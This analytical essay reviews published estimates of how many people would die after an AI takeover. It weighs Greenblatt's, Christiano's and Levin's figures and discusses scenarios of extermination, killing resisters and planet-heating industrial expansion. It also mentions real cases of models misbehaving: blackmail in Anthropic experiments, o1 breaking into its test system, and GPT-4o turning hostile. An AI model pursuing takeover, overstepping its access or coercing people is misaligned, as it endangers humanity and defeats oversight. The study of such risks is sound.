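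An AI that has just taken over has fewer machines to spare. If the same search occupied a tenth of its industry, it would fall about six weeks behind and lose one part in 47 billion of what it could reach. It could lose far more if a rival were growing in the meantime, or if it needed those machines to keep its own power stations running. Such an AI has a good reason to put off searching for the fishing families.

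### An AI with all the time it wants

Even if an AI put off hunting down the last survivors, they may not be saved. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that once people have permanently lost control, an AI would have billions of years to cause extinction by any means it chose.

Over such long periods, even small dangers add up. If the survivors had a 1% chance of dying out in each century, they would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a hundred thousand. Their numbers might also grow until an AI that had ignored them had to decide what to do about them. Five thousand people whose population grew by 1% a year would number about 100 million after a thousand years.

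Still, having billions of years to kill the survivors wouldn't give an AI a reason to do it. An AI that slightly preferred people to survive could use that time to protect them from asteroids and epidemics. And when most people ask whether an AI takeover would kill everyone, they don't mean whether the survivors' descendants would die out after a hundred thousand years. Greenblatt counts only deaths within 300 years, and if the risk of extinction were 1% a century, the survivors would have a 97% chance of lasting that long.

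Forecasters expect more harm over longer periods. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters who assumed that AI could replace all human labour by 2070 put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. AI experts' estimates rose only from 6% to 7%, so most of the danger they saw was in this century. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. Their estimates of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. They were closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the two groups may still have disagreed about whether anyone would survive.

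### When there is nowhere to hide

Hiding works best against an AI that is too weak to change the whole planet. Such an AI has to find people one group at a time, and the more people it kills, the fewer are left to repair its machines. It may also be defeated before it finishes. The people it fails to reach would be those living farthest from anything it needs.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk FAQ site AISafety.info, argues that hiding is much less useful against an AI whose industry keeps growing. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius, and antibodies can stop a pandemic, but neither distance nor immunity would protect people from an industrial civilisation that expands until it runs short of matter and energy. If it needed the whole surface of the Earth, or heated all of it, people on remote islands would die with everyone else, even if the AI never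 looked for them.

A quarantine can't keep heat out. A sealed shelter could for a time, but 5,000 people who grew their food under lamps would need about 50 megawatts, the output of a small nuclear reactor. They would also need cooling, fuel and spare parts for as long as they lived there, and nobody has built a shelter that could provide all this without outside industry.

The AI's industry would have to affect nearly the entire planet to kill the last survivors, and a smaller change might leave some people alive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one such change.

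In their story, machines do nearly all the work and own most of the wealth, and it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food on it. Nobody is killed on purpose except some protesters, whom the machines treat as pests. Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

The word "most" matters there, and Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean killing almost everyone as well as killing everyone. People who produce their own food would again be the most likely to survive, unless the machines also took their land and water or made the climate too hot for any crop to grow.

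Greenblatt's guesses for Redwood Research fit this difference between weak and strong AIs. He gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion after a takeover would cause extinction, and only a 5% chance that the takeover itself would if the expansion didn't.

The same people could face both dangers in turn. Suppose a weak AI kills most of humanity but leaves 100,000 people in mountain valleys because it can't spare the machines to find them. They might live there undisturbed for decades while it rebuilds. But if its energy use on Earth eventually reached a thousand times humanity's current use, the planet would be about 12°C warmer, and their harvests could fail before they saw any machines.

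## How many people would die, according to those who have estimated it?

People who worry about AI often state a p(doom), their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports a p(doom) of about 20% for Elon Musk, 10 to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. We can't tell from these numbers how many people would die in a takeover, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

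A p(doom) also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. He therefore thought that a takeover, if it happened, would have about a 50% chance of killing most people.

No AI has ever taken over, so all the estimates below are judgements, not measurements. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

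### What each estimate covers

Replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions was more like 50% than 99%. Greenblatt gave figures in the same discussion, later lowered them, and published a fuller estimate for Redwood Research in 2025. Levin, a critic of that estimate, gave a much higher one in 2026.

Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that building a superintelligence soon, with anything like today's methods, would be a death sentence, and that people often mishear him as warning of a tiny risk that deserves attention. He gives no percentage and says the field has no meaningful statistics of the kind climate scientists use.

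*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online survey from December 2025, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

| Who | What the estimate assumes | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Billions of deaths | About 50% likely |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AI takeover | Deaths, but not of people the AI freezes and later revives | 50% chance that over 99% die; 33% that everyone does |
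| Greenblatt, revising his 2023 figures | AI takeover | The same | 40% chance that most people die; 20% that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Deaths, including uploads that people would reject; extinction within 300 years | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Someone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods | Everyone's death | Close to certain, with no figure |
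| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Someone builds AGI | Mass loss of life | Median of 15% |
| Levin, 2026 | AI takeover | Deaths | 89% of people die on average |

The poll's 15% is much lower than most of the other figures, partly because it allows for the possibility that AGI never leads to a takeover. It is also the median of only 12 answers. In the same survey, about 80% of 21 people did not count disempowerment as doom, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect very different outcomes.

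Estimators disagree more about how to treat copies of people. In the discussion under the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that uploads nobody ever runs count as dead, but he expects that an AI with any reason to run them would, because it would take so few resources. In a response to Greenblatt, Soares called selling copies to aliens too exotic, and too much like death, to need mentioning when he explains the basic danger.

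The estimates also differ in how soon people would die. Greenblatt imagines most deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, though the last survivors might live much longer.

### Greenblatt's sum

Greenblatt first considers industrial expansion. He combines his estimates of an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough.

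Small motive exists and is enough: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

But he also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, which would probably overcome those obstacles. That reduces the 20% to about 15%:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

This leaves 28% of takeovers in which the expansion kills a large share of people. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, so he lowers the figure to 25%. That includes the 15% of takeovers in which he thinks everyone dies. He doesn't explain how he chose 15%, but it is also the percentage of takeovers in which he expects the AI to have no motive to spare anyone.

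Two other causes add to the chance of extinction. He gives a 4% chance that the AI wipes people out because it wants them dead or changed beyond recognition. If the expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does.

Adding the figures: 15 + 4 + 5 = 24%

Treating the causes as independent: 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%

He rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he thinks about 35% of people die on average:

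0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't show how he got 35%, but his other figures support it. They imply that the expansion kills about 16% of people on average in cases where it leaves survivors. A takeover that leaves survivors kills about 21%. Together, the two kill about 34%, not counting deaths caused by any AI that wants to harm people.

His total of 50% is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean he expects half of humanity to die in any particular takeover.

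### What if the AI has less reason to spare people?

Greenblatt's sceptical reader put the chance that an AI would have a small motive to spare people, from kindness or trade, at no more than 10 to 15%. Christiano wrote that he could imagine the chance of an AI caring a bit about people being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

Another commenter thought kindness had at most about a 25% chance of working, and doubted that trade had even a 10% chance of letting us straightforwardly survive. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is at most about 33%.

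The table shows Greenblatt's sum with these figures in place of his 85% and his other guesses unchanged. The calculation assumes that an AI with no motive kills everyone through industrial expansion.

| Chance of a small motive | Whose figure | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Greenblatt | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | The lowest Christiano could see | 54% | 70% |
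| 33% | The other commenter's limits combined | 70% | 80% |
| 15% | The sceptical reader's upper figure | 86% | 91% |
| 10% | The sceptical reader's lower figure | 91% | 94% |

Someone can therefore accept nearly all of Greenblatt's reasoning and still expect extinction. The last two rows are slightly too high if some AIs never expand quickly. But even if one in ten of the AIs with no motive to spare people left them alive, the chance of extinction would be about 80%.

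Greenblatt's later comments give some reason to doubt his 85% estimate of the chance that an AI would have a motive to keep people alive. He gave a 35% chance that an AI intrinsically cares enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on this. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the same incentive, but only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If kindness and trade were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of a motive would be 84%, close to his original figure. If the conditions held only half the time, it would be 59%, and the chance of extinction, by the method in the table, would be 46%.

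There is also reason to doubt that an AI's kindness and others' willingness to pay for our survival are independent, as Greenblatt accepts. If he learned that humans, after thinking it over, wouldn't help other humans survive, he would expect both less kindness from an AI and fewer willing buyers.

In the same discussion, he became somewhat more pessimistic, raising the chance that expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%. He also gave about a 25% chance of something that is effectively extinction. If that 25% also refers only to expansion, adding his other causes would bring the total chance of extinction to about 32%. He says much of the change comes from uncertainty about what should count as extinction, but elsewhere in the discussion he says that counting people uploaded without informed consent as dead makes little difference to his numbers.

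### Very few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin thinks the deaths would probably be either few or nearly total. His figures cover all the ways superintelligence might turn out, including those with no takeover:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like captivity | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

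He says this comes to about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. He doesn't give the steps, but we can get the same result by treating the first two rows as the takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the second:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

This assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last row came from takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. Greenblatt does include such takeovers, so this assumption may explain part of the gap between the estimates.

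The 89% is also an average share of people killed, not a chance of extinction. In the same reconstruction, the first row makes up 78% of takeovers, including those in which a few people survive as captives. If that happened in a quarter of the takeovers in that row, 59% of all takeovers would end in extinction, but the average number of deaths would hardly change.

Levin mainly argues that people would fight back, so billions are unlikely to die passively as factories spread. People who saw that the oceans were going to boil would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For the AI to kill billions only by accident, it would have to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to prevent the deaths its industry caused afterwards.

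That combination is indeed odd if disarming people peacefully takes more resources than killing them. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its prospects to avoid a massacre would surely accept a month's delay to keep the Earth habitable. But peaceful disarmament may be the safest way to win, in which case an AI could choose it without being kind. Greenblatt points out that the killing in *AI 2027* hardly improves the AI's chances, because by then it has almost won, and that killing people earlier would have risked a stronger response. He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. An AI that meets resistance has a reason to destroy armies and factories, but much less reason to pursue people who have neither.

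If Levin is right about resistance, however, Greenblatt's 5% chance of extinction from the takeover itself is far too low. Raising it to 50% would bring the total chance of extinction to 59%, even with an 85% chance that the AI has a small motive to spare people. Greenblatt therefore disagrees with Levin mainly about whether an AI would need to exterminate people to win, and with his sceptical reader mainly about whether it would have any reason to spare them.

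Levin also expects our defences to fail all at once. Hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Once such defences fail, deaths can rise suddenly.

This is a good reason to expect many deaths, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone would die. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, who had no effective medicine. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, and the killers in Rwanda in 1994 murdered perhaps three-quarters of the Tutsi there. Armies eventually stopped both genocides, but no outside army would stop an AI that had beaten everyone. So these cases don't refute Levin, but they show that a defenceless population can suffer enormous losses without dying out.

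### Is half a narrow target?

Levin thinks that few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. He compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, he says, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a share like 35% or 50%. Few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that about half the passengers can survive.

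An airliner crash is a poor comparison for a takeover that works through shortages. Passengers are in the same place and hit the ground at the same moment, while people on Earth are spread over many places with different food supplies and dangers. Cities, for example, would starve long before fishing villages. If the world were divided into a thousand equally populated regions, each with an independent and even chance of losing everyone or no one, about half of all people would almost always die.

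It is a better comparison for a danger that reaches everywhere at once. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that an industry whose waste heat has warmed the Earth by 6°C would only have to double once more to warm it by 12°C. If the industry doubles every year, the period in which many people die but many can still survive may be short. Levin notes that electronics can survive in far more climates than people can, so an AI that changed the climate to suit itself would probably not choose one that happened to suit half of us.

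His other example is nuclear weapons. For thousands of years nobody could destroy a city centre in an instant, but within a few decades of Hiroshima people could do it tens of thousands of times over. A superintelligence might likewise be able to kill humanity many times over. If so, an AI trying to kill people would be unlikely to stop halfway for lack of power. But being able to kill everyone doesn't mean the AI would try, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

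A commenter under *Quick polls on AGI doom* reached a similar conclusion from a different argument, that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those in power end up dead. Another participant replied that humans wiped out their closest competitors but show a little kindness to many other species that are slightly in the way. So whether the middle outcomes would last again depends on whether the AI has some small reason to leave people alone.

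Even by Levin's figures, about 22% of takeovers kill more than 1% of people but fewer than 99%, if all the cases in his first two rows are takeovers.

### An AI that acts irrationally

Most of the calculations about galaxies and delays assume an AI that compares its options carefully. Levin doubts that a real one would. He says today's AIs have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious character when they defy people, and he expects the first dangerous systems to be similar in some ways. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world, and which therefore sets out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

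Greenblatt allows for an AI that neglects to save people, but Levin describes an AI that goes out of its way to kill them, and that AI would not spare people just because they need few resources.

The evidence from current models is mixed. GPT-4o's hostile answers after training on insecure code fit Levin's description. But the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment did harm mostly when they had a reason to, and OpenAI's o1 broke into part of its test system because that was a sensible way to finish its task. In both cases, the models did things their developers didn't want, but they weren't acting like someone having a psychotic episode.

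An AI also has to be fairly stable to take over the world and then run mines, power stations and chip factories. If it broke down seriously before the takeover, people would have a chance to notice and stop it. Afterwards, copies of the AI could check one another, although copies with the same flaw might all break down in the same way. Irrationality could also save people, for instance if it made an AI attached to them.

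But an AI that spares people by mistake can still kill them later, while one that kills everyone by mistake can't undo it. If the AI had a 1% chance each year of breaking down and killing everyone, the chance of extinction from this cause alone would be 63% after a century and 95% after 300 years, the period Greenblatt uses.

Nobody knows whether the yearly chance would be close to 1%, and a superintelligence might repair the flaw within days. But if there were a 20% chance that such a breakdown would kill everyone at some point in the 300 years, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 22% to 38%, with his other guesses unchanged.
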